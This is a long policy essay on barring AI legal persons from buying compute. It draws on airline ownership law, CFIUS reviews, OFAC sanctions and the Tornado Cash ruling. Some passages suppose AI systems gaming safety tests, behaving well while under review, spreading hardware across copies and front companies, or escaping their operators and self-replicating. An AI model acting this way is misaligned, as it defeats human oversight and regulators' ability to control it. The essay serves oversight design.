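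The Virgin Group's money also gave it influence. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that the group had put up a quarter of the initial $177 million and lent the airline $53 million. More than half of that total of about $97 million was therefore a loan, which a count of shares would leave out. A lender has no vote, but it can set conditions on further borrowing and demand repayment if the company breaks them. It can also refuse to lend again, so a company that expects to need more loans has good reason to please its lender.

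A veto also gives power without ownership. Someone who can veto an airline's spending cannot order it to lease a particular plane, but can reject every other plane until the airline proposes that one. A brand licence or supply contract gives the licensor or supplier similar power if the company could not operate without it.

The airline addressed each of these powers in its revised plan. It agreed to remove the Virgin Group's vetoes over certain contracts and spending, amend the loans, limit Reid's tenure and reduce the number of foreign directors, as AviationPros' *U.S. DOT Clears Virgin America to Begin Flying* reported. It also agreed to revise the trademark licence so that it could operate independently of the British airline Virgin Atlantic, and to notify the Department before taking more money from foreign investors.

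In March 2007, the US Department of Transportation proposed accepting Virgin America's new arrangement (*Order to Show Cause*, 2007). A flight attendants' union objected that Branson's Virgin Group could still exert control, and that the plan's voting trust, in which a trustee holds shares and casts their votes, gave too little protection. The department approved the airline in May despite these objections (US Department of Transportation, 2007). When it reviewed the airline's citizenship again some years later, the Virgin Group still owned 25 percent and Americans held seven of the nine board seats, according to PhocusWire's *Virgin America still a citizen and CEO Cush gets a board seat*.

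The process took about seventeen months. By the end of 2006 the airline had 169 employees and nine aircraft but no permission to fly. Rival airlines and pilots' unions, which had strong reasons to find fault with the application, also helped the Department, and their lawyers and outside experts could see the confidential files. A compute regulator could copy this procedure for a few very large buyers, but it would be far too slow to use on every company that orders servers.

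### Requiring human owners

A legislature could adapt the airline test to require human owners. For example, a company could hold large amounts of compute only if humans held at least 75 percent of its equity and votes, made up two-thirds of its board, and actually controlled it, and its chief executive was human. AI legal persons could not hold the hardware in their own names, but together they could own up to a quarter of any company that did.

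The main advantage of a human-ownership rule is that the company would have to prove that it qualifies. Virgin America had to show that it was a citizen, and the Department did not have to prove that Branson controlled it. Similarly, a data-centre company that could not say who controlled a Cayman fund among its owners would fail. Under a ban that names only AI buyers, the seller or the government would have to find the AI legal person at the end of the chain of owners.

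The rule would stop some of the automated companies that Argentina may soon allow. Their human administrators would not have to own shares, so some of these companies could have no human owner.

According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), President Milei has replied to critics that legal personhood would make AI companies easier to govern, because authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. These powers are useful, but authorities would use them after something had gone wrong, whereas an ownership requirement would apply before the company acquired the hardware.

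Human ownership is hard to define for organizations that have no human owners. Universities, charities and cities have no shareholders, yet may have good reasons to buy compute. A state-owned electricity company belongs to a government, which no human owns. Drafters could count such organizations as human-owned if humans appoint and can remove their governing boards, but the test would then measure control rather than ownership for this part of the economy.

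Drafters would also have to decide what rights a minority stake carries. In Britain, changing a company's constitution takes 75 percent of the votes cast, so an AI legal person with 25 percent could often block a change if some other shareholders did not vote. The law could restrict AI legal persons to non-voting shares without vetoes. AI legal persons would still earn a share of the profits, which they could spend elsewhere. The law would also need to limit loans, because an AI legal person that could not buy more shares could lend the company money instead and attach conditions to the loan.

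### Natural-person control

*The Rights Monster* (2026), by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls for human control in a broader sense. It opposes legal personhood for AI and recommends that natural persons, meaning human beings, control AI systems. It also recommends that AI systems be registered and that their decisions be readable by humans in court, so that nobody can use an AI system to avoid liability.

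Part of their case concerns companies run by AI systems that are not themselves legal persons. They report that Delaware is exploring a type of single-member company that an AI agent would run entirely. Companies have gained many rights over the centuries, and an AI system running one could use them all. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that in the United States these include the right to spend money on influencing elections.

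An ownership requirement alone would not satisfy Hoel and Aguirre's recommendation, because humans could own every share in a company and leave every decision to an AI agent. A control requirement alone would also be weak, since an AI legal person that owned the company could dismiss its human managers. A rule on compute would therefore need to require both human ownership and human control, and airline law shows that one statute can include both kinds of requirement.

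The two authors also argue that almost any right granted to AI would lead to more, until humans lost power. People readily see AI systems as human, and the systems can argue for their own rights. Their argument is a reason for caution about the 25 percent allowance, because AI investors would have the money and a motive to seek a higher limit.

The foreign-ownership laws offer mixed evidence on whether such limits last. The FCC can waive the 25 percent benchmark entirely, and Congress has opened reactor licences to many foreign owners. But these changes did not give foreigners the right to vote in American elections, which suggests that a legislature can relax a limit on property without granting other rights. The comparison is imperfect because AI legal persons, unlike foreign investors, could copy themselves and may be more likely to persuade people that they are oppressed.

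Hoel would reserve rights for conscious humans and the organisations they form, which he says can include AI. The difficulty is deciding how much of a company's work an AI system can do before the humans no longer control the company.

### When humans follow an AI's advice

Suppose three humans own all the shares in a data-centre company and are its only directors. Before each meeting they ask an AI system what to buy, whom to hire and which customers to accept, and they approve whatever it recommends. Measured by shares, votes and board seats, the company is 100 percent human, but the AI system makes its decisions.

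Company law already deals with people who run a company without being directors. In Britain, a "shadow director" is a person whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that Australian law defines an officer to include someone who takes part in a corporation's decisions without having the title. The definition also covers someone with the capacity to significantly affect the corporation's financial standing.

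The definitions of shadow director and officer both refer to a person, so an AI system without legal status falls outside them, however closely the directors follow its advice. If the law made the system a legal person, it could become a shadow director or an officer, and the company might then fail a human-control test. Personhood would make hidden control easier to regulate in this way, but a company could avoid failing the test by taking advice from a system that had never registered as a legal person.

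British law also makes an exception for professional advice, so directors may follow their lawyer on every legal question without making the lawyer a shadow director. An AI legal person that sold business advice would probably claim the same exception. How often directors follow an adviser is weak evidence of control, because a careful board may accept 98 percent of a good adviser's recommendations. A careless board may also reject a few at random to look independent.

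The Virgin America case suggests better evidence. American law allows arm's-length franchise agreements with foreign airlines, and a company could similarly subscribe to an AI service that it was free to cancel. The regulator would need to know whether the company could replace the system without closing down, whether the directors had another source of information, and who had chosen the directors. In the airline case, Delta cited the Department's position that Americans appointed by a foreigner, or otherwise beholden to one, count as foreign. A compute law could likewise disregard human directors whom an AI legal person had recruited or paid.

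The regulator could also make directors write down their own view of a large purchase before seeing the AI system's recommendation. If they could not explain what the hardware was for, their approval would mean little. This would take time, and directors could ask a second AI system to write the explanation, so the regulator would probably learn more from interviews than from written statements.

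Control tests also examine one company at a time. Suppose a hundred data-centre companies, all with human owners, take advice from the same AI system. Each might pass the test because it could switch to another adviser, yet together they would give that system influence over more hardware than any one of them owns. An ownership cap would also miss this influence, because it counts shares and the AI system would hold none. The regulator would have to ask every large holder of compute which system advises it, and ask again whenever the company changed its software.

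## Review of individual acquisitions: the CFIUS model against a fixed ban

American law limits foreign ownership of broadcasters, reactors and airlines, but not of most other businesses. For those, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews deals one at a time for threats to national security. A legislature could set up a similar review for purchases by AI legal persons, which would allow harmless ones instead of banning them all.

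### Which deals CFIUS covers

CFIUS dates from 1975. Its core power is to review deals that would give a foreigner control of an American business. In 2018 Congress extended this to some minority stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, sensitive personal data or listed kinds of infrastructure. CFIUS can review such a stake if it gives the investor access to non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say in important decisions. A similar power over AI investors would help when one sought a board seat and 5 percent of a data-centre company, a deal that a 25 percent cap would allow.

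The 2018 reform also covers purchases and leases of land near military bases, ports and other sensitive sites, even if the buyer or tenant doesn't acquire a business. CFIUS reported that in November 2024 the Treasury widened the land powers again and raised the maximum fines.

CFIUS covers only foreign buyers, and an AI legal person created under Delaware law would not be foreign. It also covers purchases of businesses and land but not of ordinary goods, so a foreign-owned company can order ten thousand accelerators for an American warehouse without its approval. A system for reviewing AI purchases of compute would therefore have to handle transactions that CFIUS does not review, and that are far more common than those it does.

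### From filing to decision

Filing is mostly voluntary, but it is mandatory for some investments in companies that make critical technology and for some large stakes bought by investors with substantial foreign-government ownership. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that CFIUS can open a review of any deal within its powers, filed or not, with no time limit. Companies file because clearance gives them a safe harbour, which means CFIUS will not reopen the deal unless, for example, they misled it or seriously broke an agreement with it.

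The companies can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. It may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review itself, or say that it cannot decide from the declaration alone.

A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days, which draws on a threat analysis from the intelligence agencies, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office (2024). CFIUS can then investigate for up to 45 more days, plus another 15 in extraordinary circumstances. It investigates deals involving critical infrastructure unless it determines that they will not harm national security. If CFIUS finds a risk that no conditions would resolve, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and may forbid it or order the buyer to sell.

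These limits add up to 120 days. The process can take longer because CFIUS may let companies withdraw and refile a notice, which restarts the time limits.

CFIUS published its figures for 2025 in August 2026:

| Step | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Declarations | 140, of which CFIUS cleared 92 |
| Full notices | 207 |
| Investigations | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61, of which companies refiled 51 |
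| Notices with conditions attached | 25 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 |

Companies abandoned seven deals because CFIUS either found no adequate conditions or offered conditions they would not accept, and another three for commercial reasons. Cases rarely require a presidential decision. Over ten years, CFIUS received 2,263 notices and presidents made nine decisions. Four of the nine decisions came in 2024 and 2025, however, and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) sees more deals ending badly even though the number of filings has levelled off.

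CFIUS cleared 67 percent of deals in the first stage, within the 30 days allowed for a declaration or the 45 for a notice. That figure doesn't count the more than 120 days in total when government shutdowns paused the deadlines. CFIUS also could not accept new cases on time during a shutdown. A law requiring similar review of AI purchases would have to specify whether a buyer may proceed while the reviewing office is closed, whereas a fixed ban would stay in force during a shutdown.

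CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible ones, most of them probably harmless or outside its powers, and investigated only 90. It opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for filings on nine.

### Conditions instead of refusal

When CFIUS finds a risk, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, which lets the deal proceed on conditions. Its 2025 agreements include requirements to keep computer networks separate, locate equipment only in the United States, and let only authorised people into certain systems. Some require a government-approved security officer or director inside the company, or approval before the foreign owner increases its stake.

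A regulator could use similar terms for a data centre that an AI legal person owns. A human security officer could control who logs in and have the power to shut the servers down, and auditors could inspect the records of what ran on them.

However, CFIUS has to keep checking that companies comply with its conditions. At the end of 2025 it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and its member agencies made 40 site visits during the year, about one visit for every six of these. It also relies on company reports, outside auditors and security staff it has approved. This may be enough for a company whose human managers fear fines, but an AI system could change what it runs on its servers within minutes, so CFIUS would learn little from an annual report.

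Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel shows how far the conditions for approving a deal can go. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June after a new review. The companies signed a security agreement and gave the American government a golden share, a single share that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad or closing certain plants early.

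A government could hold a golden share in every company that an AI legal person owns, with a veto over buying more accelerators or selling existing ones. The veto would let humans block decisions, as the Virgin Group once could at Virgin America. But the government could veto only decisions that someone brings to it as a shareholder. It can hear about an order for servers in advance, but a program can train a new model on servers the company already owns without a board resolution.

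### MineOne: a lawful machine in the wrong place

MineOne was a group of companies registered in the British Virgin Islands and Delaware, and Chinese nationals ultimately owned most of it. In June 2022 it bought twelve acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, within a mile of an air force base that houses nuclear missiles. It fitted out the site for cryptocurrency mining, which uses specialised computers.

MineOne did not notify CFIUS of the purchase. CFIUS investigated after a tip from the public, and President Biden ordered the company off the land in May 2024, nearly two years after the purchase. His order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (Federal Register, 2024), is based on the site's location and on foreign-made equipment "potentially capable" of helping with surveillance. It does not allege that MineOne spied on anyone. CFIUS considered a mitigation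 agreement but concluded that none would meet the legal requirement to be effective and verifiable.

MineOne had 90 days to remove its equipment and improvements and 120 days to sell the land. In the meantime it could not have "physical or logical access" to the site except to carry out the order. Logical access means access through a network, which is what would matter for an AI owner. MineOne had to certify its compliance every week and tell CFIUS who the buyer would be. CFIUS then had ten business days to object, and could consider whether the buyer had family, financial or employment ties to MineOne. This keeps an owner from retaining control through a connected buyer, much as firearms law keeps a felon from retaining control of his guns by leaving them with his brother.

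The order was the first presidential prohibition under the 2018 powers over real estate deals, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024). CoStar News' *Wyoming Data Center Site Up for Grabs After US Bans China-Controlled Firm* reported that a Las Vegas firm already had an agreement to buy the site, and that the local development group that had sold it to MineOne considered taking it back.

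The MineOne case supports reviewing acquisitions individually. It is legal to own cryptocurrency-mining computers and to own twelve acres in Cheyenne, but putting the computers on that land created a risk because it is beside a missile base. Someone drafting a list of forbidden assets would probably not have anticipated that combination.

Removing the equipment and selling the land could end the risk of surveillance, but could not recover information already gathered. Similarly, an order to sell a data centre could not undo two years of training done there, so compute purchases would have to be reviewed before delivery, and filing would have to be mandatory.

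Mitigation would also have to pass the test that MineOne failed. If a regulator could not tell self-improvement from ordinary work, an honest reviewer would have to refuse most large compute purchases. Review would then have much the same effect as a ban, but would be slower and more expensive.

### Ralls: what the government owes a buyer

In March 2012, Ralls, an American corporation owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies with wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. CFIUS restricted Ralls's access to the land and stopped construction, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

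Ralls sued, and in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the order had taken the company's property without the due process that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. According to the law firm Wiley's *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014), the government had to tell Ralls about the official action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The court did not examine whether the wind farms were dangerous, because the statute leaves that judgment to the president. By November 2014 the government had handed over documents but had not changed its decision to make Ralls sell, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review of Chinese*.

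An AI legal person that owned property under state law would have a good argument for the same protection that corporations already have. Under individual review, the government would then have to disclose its unclassified reasons for thinking a particular system dangerous. These might include the results of safety tests, and a system that learned how it had failed a test could prepare for the next one. The government could classify the tests, but then developers could not use them openly.

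Under a fixed ban, the hearing would be short because the only questions would be whether the buyer is an AI legal person and whether the goods are on the list. The buyer would not learn from either answer how to look safer.

*Ralls* also affects how a ban should work. The government argued in effect that Ralls had accepted the risk by buying without asking first. The court disagreed, because Ralls was already the owner under state law and had not waived its rights by skipping a voluntary review. A ban that lets the sale go through and confiscates the chips afterwards would invite the same litigation. If the statute instead prevented ownership from ever passing to an AI legal person, the buyer would have little to claim beyond a refund.

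### Rules and standards

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the two approaches in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a law against driving at an excessive speed is a standard. A lawmaker who writes a rule works out in advance what to forbid, while a standard leaves drivers, police and judges to work it out in each case. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to apply, so they are better for conduct that occurs often and in much the same form.

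An asset-class ban is a rule, while CFIUS applies a standard to each acquisition. If the ban costs *D* more to draft than a review law, and each review costs *C* more than looking up a buyer in the register, the ban becomes cheaper once the number of purchases exceeds *D/C*. With invented figures of $10 million for *D* and $200,000 for *C*, the ban would be cheaper after 50 purchases.

AI legal persons making 5,000 accelerator purchases a day would make 50 in about fifteen minutes. In 2025, however, CFIUS received only seven notices about companies that generate, transmit or distribute electricity. At that rate 50 reviews would take seven years, and each power company differs from the last in ways that a rule might miss. Kaplow's argument that rules suit frequent, similar cases therefore favours a ban for accelerators, which are standardised goods, and makes review a serious option for infrastructure.

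Kaplow also observed that a standard can turn into something like a rule as decisions accumulate and people learn from them. CFIUS benefits little from this because the law requires it to keep filings confidential, including whether a company filed at all. Outsiders learn details mostly from the rare cases that reach the president. A regulator of AI purchases could publish its reasons, although this would again help AI systems trying to pass review.

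### Errors in both directions

A ban blocks harmless purchases, and a reviewer sometimes clears dangerous ones. Which mistake does more harm overall depends on how often each occurs and how bad it is.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 large purchases of compute are dangerous. A ban blocks all 1,000, including the 980 harmless ones. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the dangerous purchases and wrongly refuse 5 percent of the harmless ones, they let through 931 harmless purchases and 2 dangerous ones. Even if reviews cost nothing, the ban is better when a dangerous purchase does more than about 466 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

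If reviewers catch only half of the dangerous purchases, 10 get through and the figure falls to about 93. The case for review depends heavily on how well officials can judge an AI system. CFIUS can consult decades of intelligence about a foreign government, including its record on weapons proliferation, but a new AI system may have existed for only a few weeks, and it has a reason to behave well while officials are deciding.

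These figures are based on the assumption that the ban catches every AI buyer. In practice, some straw buyers and human-fronted companies would escape both systems, though a reviewer can at least ask who else is behind a deal. CFIUS also considers whether an investor has made several acquisitions in one sector or supply chain, which could reveal an AI system slowly accumulating hardware through many small companies.

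### How many filings there would be

If AI legal persons made 5,000 purchases a day, they would make 1,825,000 a year. CFIUS dealt with 347 declarations and notices in 2025, so a new office that reviewed each purchase would have about 5,260 times CFIUS's caseload. If each review took 45 days, 225,000 cases would be open at any time. Even if each review took only an hour of work, the office would need about a thousand full-time officials.

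To get down to 347 filings, the law would have to exempt all but one purchase in 5,260. The price threshold this requires depends on how much of the trade consists of large orders. Suppose the smallest purchase is $1,000 and the share of purchases above a given price is (1,000/price)<sup>a</sup>. This is a power law, a pattern that many economic quantities roughly follow, and a lower *a* means more very large purchases. The last column assumes an accelerator costs $30,000.

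| Value of *a* | Threshold for 347 filings a year | Accelerators at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $0.3 million | 10 |
| 1.0 | $5.3 million | 175 |
| 0.8 | $45 million | 1,490 |

No AI legal persons exist, so there is no data on their purchases and the choice of row is a guess. But an order for ten thousand accelerators would cost $300 million, which exceeds the threshold in every row. A CFIUS-sized office could therefore review the largest single orders.

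The threshold would depend on the office's workload instead of the danger. If trade grew tenfold and the staff did not, the middle threshold would rise to $53 million, or about 1,750 accelerators. AI legal persons could then buy more without review when there were more of them.

A buyer could also stay below the threshold by splitting its orders, so it would be better to count its total holdings. The law could require a filing when an AI legal person reaches 100 accelerators and again each time its holdings double. A system that grew to ten thousand accelerators would file seven times, at 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400, however it divided its orders. An office that handled 347 filings a year could review all the filings from about fifty such systems in that time.

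This would require a record of who holds which chips. Officials would also have to combine the holdings of an AI's copies. Otherwise, a hundred copies with 99 accelerators each could hold 9,900 without filing.

### Predictability and lobbying

A fixed ban lets a chip seller answer a customer at once. Under review, the seller has to hold the order or find another buyer, and the AI legal person cannot plan around a decision that might take months. Politics can also affect the outcome of a review. Two presidents made opposite decisions on Nippon Steel's bid within six months, and in 2006 Dubai Ports World gave up American port operations under pressure from Congress although CFIUS had cleared the deal.

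Buyers and chip makers would lobby the legislature over the wording of a fixed ban, mostly while it was being drafted or amended. Under review, every applicant would have a reason to lobby over its own case, and some applicants could be rich and unusually persuasive. Favours would be hard to see in an office that keeps its files confidential.

Opponents could still lobby to weaken a ban after it passed, as the loosening of the foreign-ownership rule for reactors shows, but they would have to win a public vote in the legislature to change it. An applicant for a single approval only has to persuade a few officials, and each approval makes it harder to refuse the next similar applicant.

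### Combining the two

A ban with licences makes refusal the default. An AI legal person that wanted 500 accelerators for drug research would have to apply, pay for the assessment and show that its plan was safe. If the office was closed or undecided, the ban would still apply. The office could also limit the number of licences to what its inspectors could monitor, whereas CFIUS has to handle however many filings companies make. And since an applicant would not yet own the chips, it would lose less from a refusal than Ralls lost when it was ordered to sell.

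The licensing decision is the weak point, because it requires officials to judge individual systems, which a ban is supposed to avoid. If they granted nearly every application, the ban would have little effect. Congress could guard against this by setting a ceiling that no licence may exceed.

A safe harbour allows small purchases without any filing and sends larger ones to review. This suits compute in quantities too small to matter, such as the few accelerators an AI legal person might need to run its own bookkeeping. It makes less sense for weapons, because society loses almost nothing by blocking an AI legal person from buying a single missile. Size is also a poor guide to which infrastructure purchases need review. A small substation may supply a hospital, and MineOne's twelve acres mattered because they were near a US Air Force base.

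The law could therefore ban AI legal persons from acquiring any weapons, require review of each infrastructure acquisition, and let them acquire a small amount of compute without a licence but ban anything above that, with a few licensed exceptions. Infrastructure sales are rare enough for officials to examine each one, and the law could copy CFIUS by sending them to a full investigation by default.

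The regulator could also assess buyers in advance instead of reviewing each purchase. In 2025 the Treasury started a Known Investor pilot programme, which collects detailed information from foreign investors before they file so that CFIUS can review their later deals faster. An AI legal person that had passed a thorough assessment could likewise make several purchases under that one approval. But a developer can retrain an AI system overnight, whereas a foreign pension fund usually changes little in a year. The approval would therefore have to lapse whenever the system's weights changed, and the regulator would need a way to detect the change.

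## Economic sanctions: closing a market to a named person

Economic sanctions apply to every deal a named person might make, whereas CFIUS judges one deal at a time. Sanctions work mainly by forbidding everyone else to do business with that person. The American government uses them against foreign officials, companies, armed groups and hackers. A law on AI buyers could use the same method, which puts most of the burden on banks, sellers and investment managers.

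### How a blocking order works

Blocking freezes a person's property and forbids others to deal with it. Most American blocking orders rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The act lets the president declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and then block any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

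In *Van Loon v. TREA*, Judge Don Willett (2024) describes how the US government sanctions a named person. An executive order sets out the conduct the president wants to stop, such as helping North Korea's missile programme. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then decides who has engaged in it and adds them to the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, without needing a court's permission first.

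Once a person is on the list, Americans anywhere in the world, and anyone inside the United States, must stop dealing in that person's property. A bank that holds the person's money must freeze it and report it to OFAC. The person still owns the money but cannot spend it. OFAC's definition of property includes leases, debts, contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever", so a listed person can neither buy nor rent an American company's servers. A compute ban with a similar definition would cover temporary use as well as ownership.

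Civil liability does not require fault, so the Treasury can fine a company that did not know it was dealing with a listed person, although ignorance usually lowers the fine. A criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful. A purchasing agent deceived by an AI system would not be guilty of the federal offence of straw purchasing, but could still be fined under a rule like OFAC's.

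OFAC can license otherwise illegal dealings, for one applicant or for everyone, for instance so that a listed person can pay a lawyer. Listed people can also ask OFAC to remove them, arguing that it made a mistake or that circumstances have changed. In January 2019, OFAC removed En+, the holding company of the Russian metals magnate Oleg Deripaska, nine months after listing it. Deripaska, who stayed on the list himself, had cut his stake from about 70 percent to under 45 and accepted changes to the board.

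IEEPA, like CFIUS's powers, concerns foreign interests, so it would probably not apply to an AI legal person created in the United States. Congress would have to pass a new statute and could choose how much of the sanctions system to copy.

### Closing a single market

Some sanctions leave a company free to trade but close one market to it. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the Treasury put large Russian banks and energy companies on a separate list. Americans could still do ordinary business with them but could not lend to them for more than 90 days, a limit the Treasury later shortened. They also could not buy new shares in the listed banks.

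Another measure that year barred Americans from supplying listed Russian energy companies with goods or technology for deepwater, Arctic offshore or shale oil projects. Those companies could still buy drills for ordinary wells on land.

Since 2021 a similar list has named Chinese companies that the American government links to China's military or surveillance industries. Americans may not buy these companies' publicly traded shares or bonds, but they may buy their products unless another rule forbids it.

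These measures are closer to an asset-class ban than total blocking is. The oil equipment rule is the closest because it stops the listed company from acquiring equipment, whereas the limits on debt and securities restrict how the company raises money. All of these measures leave the target with most of its business, so it still has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI rights depends on AI systems also having something to lose.

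But these measures all still apply to a list of names. Officials have to investigate each company before adding it, whereas an asset-class ban would cover a new AI legal person from its first day.

### The 50 percent rule

A list of names would achieve little if a listed person could set up a new company to avoid it. OFAC therefore treats a company as blocked if listed persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) notes that OFAC may also apply this 50 percent rule to measures short of full blocking.

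Suppose one listed person owns 30 percent of a data-centre company and another owns 25 percent. Together they own 55 percent, so Americans may not deal with the company, even if the two owners have never met. If the second owner cut its stake to 19 percent, the total would be 49 percent and Americans could deal with the company again, provided they did not deal with the listed owners.

A shareholder with 49 percent of a company can still control it. If thousands of small investors hold the rest and few of them vote, that shareholder will win almost every vote. OFAC's rule does not count this influence, because a seller can look up a percentage more easily than it can judge who controls a company. OFAC can add such a company to its list by name, but only after it discovers the shareholder's control.

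A blocked company counts as a blocked owner of other companies. If the 55 percent company owned half of a second company, the second would also be blocked, although the listed owners' share of its profits would be only 27.5 percent. But if a listed person owns only 49 percent of a holding company, a data-centre operator that the holding company wholly owns can remain unblocked.

Adding stakes together would also catch copies of one AI system that each bought a small share. But barred systems could still hold a combined 49 percent of a company, nearly twice the limit on foreigners' votes in an American airline. A compute ban could keep OFAC's method but set a much lower threshold.

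### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. Until September 2025, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company could buy freely unless the Bureau had listed it as well. The Bureau kept having to add subsidiaries, and worried that listed companies would respond by creating more.

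The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 copied OFAC's 50 percent threshold. In the Bureau's example, a company is restricted because one company on the restricted lists owns 35 percent of it and another owns 15 percent. Exporters have to find out who owns their customers, and are liable for mistakes even if they were not at fault. Government screening lists would no longer name every restricted buyer.

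The rule also applies when an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much. The exporter may not ship until it has determined the share, obtained a licence or found an exception that applies. The gun background check has the opposite default and lets a dealer complete the sale if no answer comes within three business days. A ban on AI buyers would be much stronger with the Bureau's default, because an AI system would gain nothing by using a chain of companies to make its ownership hard to trace.

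Like OFAC's rule, the Affiliates Rule depends on ownership. Board seats and management rights are a reason to investigate a company but do not automatically bring it under the rule, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The rule also exempts American companies, even those that a listed party wholly owns. An AI legal person could use a similar exemption by incorporating where it applies.

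The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Trump administration suspended it in November 2025 as a concession in a trade truce with China, as Bloomberg Law's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) scheduled the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026.

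The rule did not return, because on 9 November the Bureau published an extension of the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule itself is unchanged, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The new date matches an extension of the truce. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that China had agreed in return to suspend its limits on exports of rare earth minerals. It also advises exporters that the duty to resolve unclear ownership still applies. That advice is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's 2025 notice, which suspended all the changes the rule had made.

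The Entity List remains in force, but subsidiaries of listed companies are again free to buy unless the Bureau names them too. Nobody had shown that the subsidiaries had become safer. The government had something to gain by letting them trade, and an agency could suspend its own rule without a vote in Congress. The government could also trade away a ban on selling compute to AI legal persons, because chip makers and countries that wanted to host such buyers would gain a great deal from lifting it. Congress could make that harder by writing the ban into a statute that gives the president no power to suspend it.

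### Tornado Cash: software that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger maintained by thousands of computers. Such programs are called smart contracts. A user deposits, say, 100 units of the currency ether, receives a secret key, and later uses the key to withdraw the same amount to a new address. If many people have deposited 100 units, an observer cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

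Some Tornado Cash users had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy, such as one who wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. But North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, and OFAC put it on the sanctions list in August 2022. Three months later, OFAC replaced that listing with one that included 53 Ethereum addresses.

By then the developers had given up control of the main programs. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to change or delete those programs. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon*.

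IEEPA lets the government block property, and Willett, writing for the court, held that property has to be something a person can own. These programs didn't qualify because nobody could keep others from using them, as an owner can. The Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts. The court replied that a contract needs two parties, and the user of an unchangeable program has no other party to contract with. It considered the programs tools for providing a service, not services. The lower court had compared them to a vending machine, but unlike these programs, a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

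The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025. While it was listed, its programs kept running and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The listing could only affect people who feared American law. Some of them risked liability through no choice of their own, because anyone could send them ether through Tornado Cash.

*Van Loon* does not prevent a ban on buying accelerators, which are plainly property, but it matters if the government wants to freeze an AI system itself. Most AI systems resemble the vending machine because they have an operator who can retrain them or switch them off. A system that had escaped its operator, copied itself widely and paid for its own servers would be more like Tornado Cash. The government could still seize any server it found, but it might have trouble showing that the system was anyone's property.

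OFAC might also have trouble listing an AI system as a person, because the court left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could sanction. Legal personhood would settle that question for the AI systems that received it, and Congress could settle it for the rest by passing a law that covers AI systems with or without legal status. A regulator could not safely rely on its own broad definition instead, because the court interpreted "property" for itself and owed OFAC's reading no special deference.

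The ruling did not protect the people involved. Dutch authorities had already arrested one of the developers, and American prosecutors had charged two others with money laundering. A law against dealing with an uncontrolled AI system would similarly have to target the people who host it, pay it or sell it hardware.

### GVA Capital: a relative as proxy

In 2016 the co-founders of GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, travelled to France twice to meet the Russian billionaire and senator Suleiman Kerimov at his estate, according to ICIJ's *Venture capital firm hit with 216 million penalty for egregious violations* (2025). They wanted him to invest in Luminar, an American company that makes laser sensors for self-driving cars. Compliance Week's *OFAC hits GVA Capital with $216M penalty for servicing sanctioned Russian oligarch* reported that he invested about $20 million, and his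 nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, dealt with the firm on his behalf.

This was legal until OFAC put Kerimov on its list in April 2018. OFAC (2025) found that GVA knew he was on the list but kept managing the investment until May 2021. Mondaq's *OFAC hits venture capital firm with maximum penalty for Russia sanctions violations* explains that OFAC penalised attempts in 2018 and 2019 to sell the investment, as well as a completed transfer of rights.

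The firm also withheld records. According to Willkie (2025), it gave OFAC about 173 documents and certified that its response was complete, then produced about 1,300 more after OFAC warned it in September 2023 of a penalty. In June 2025 OFAC fined it $215,988,868, the legal maximum and nearly eleven times what Kerimov had invested. GVA did not settle or admit wrongdoing, according to Paul, Weiss' *OFAC imposes 216 million penalty on Silicon Valley venture capital firm*.

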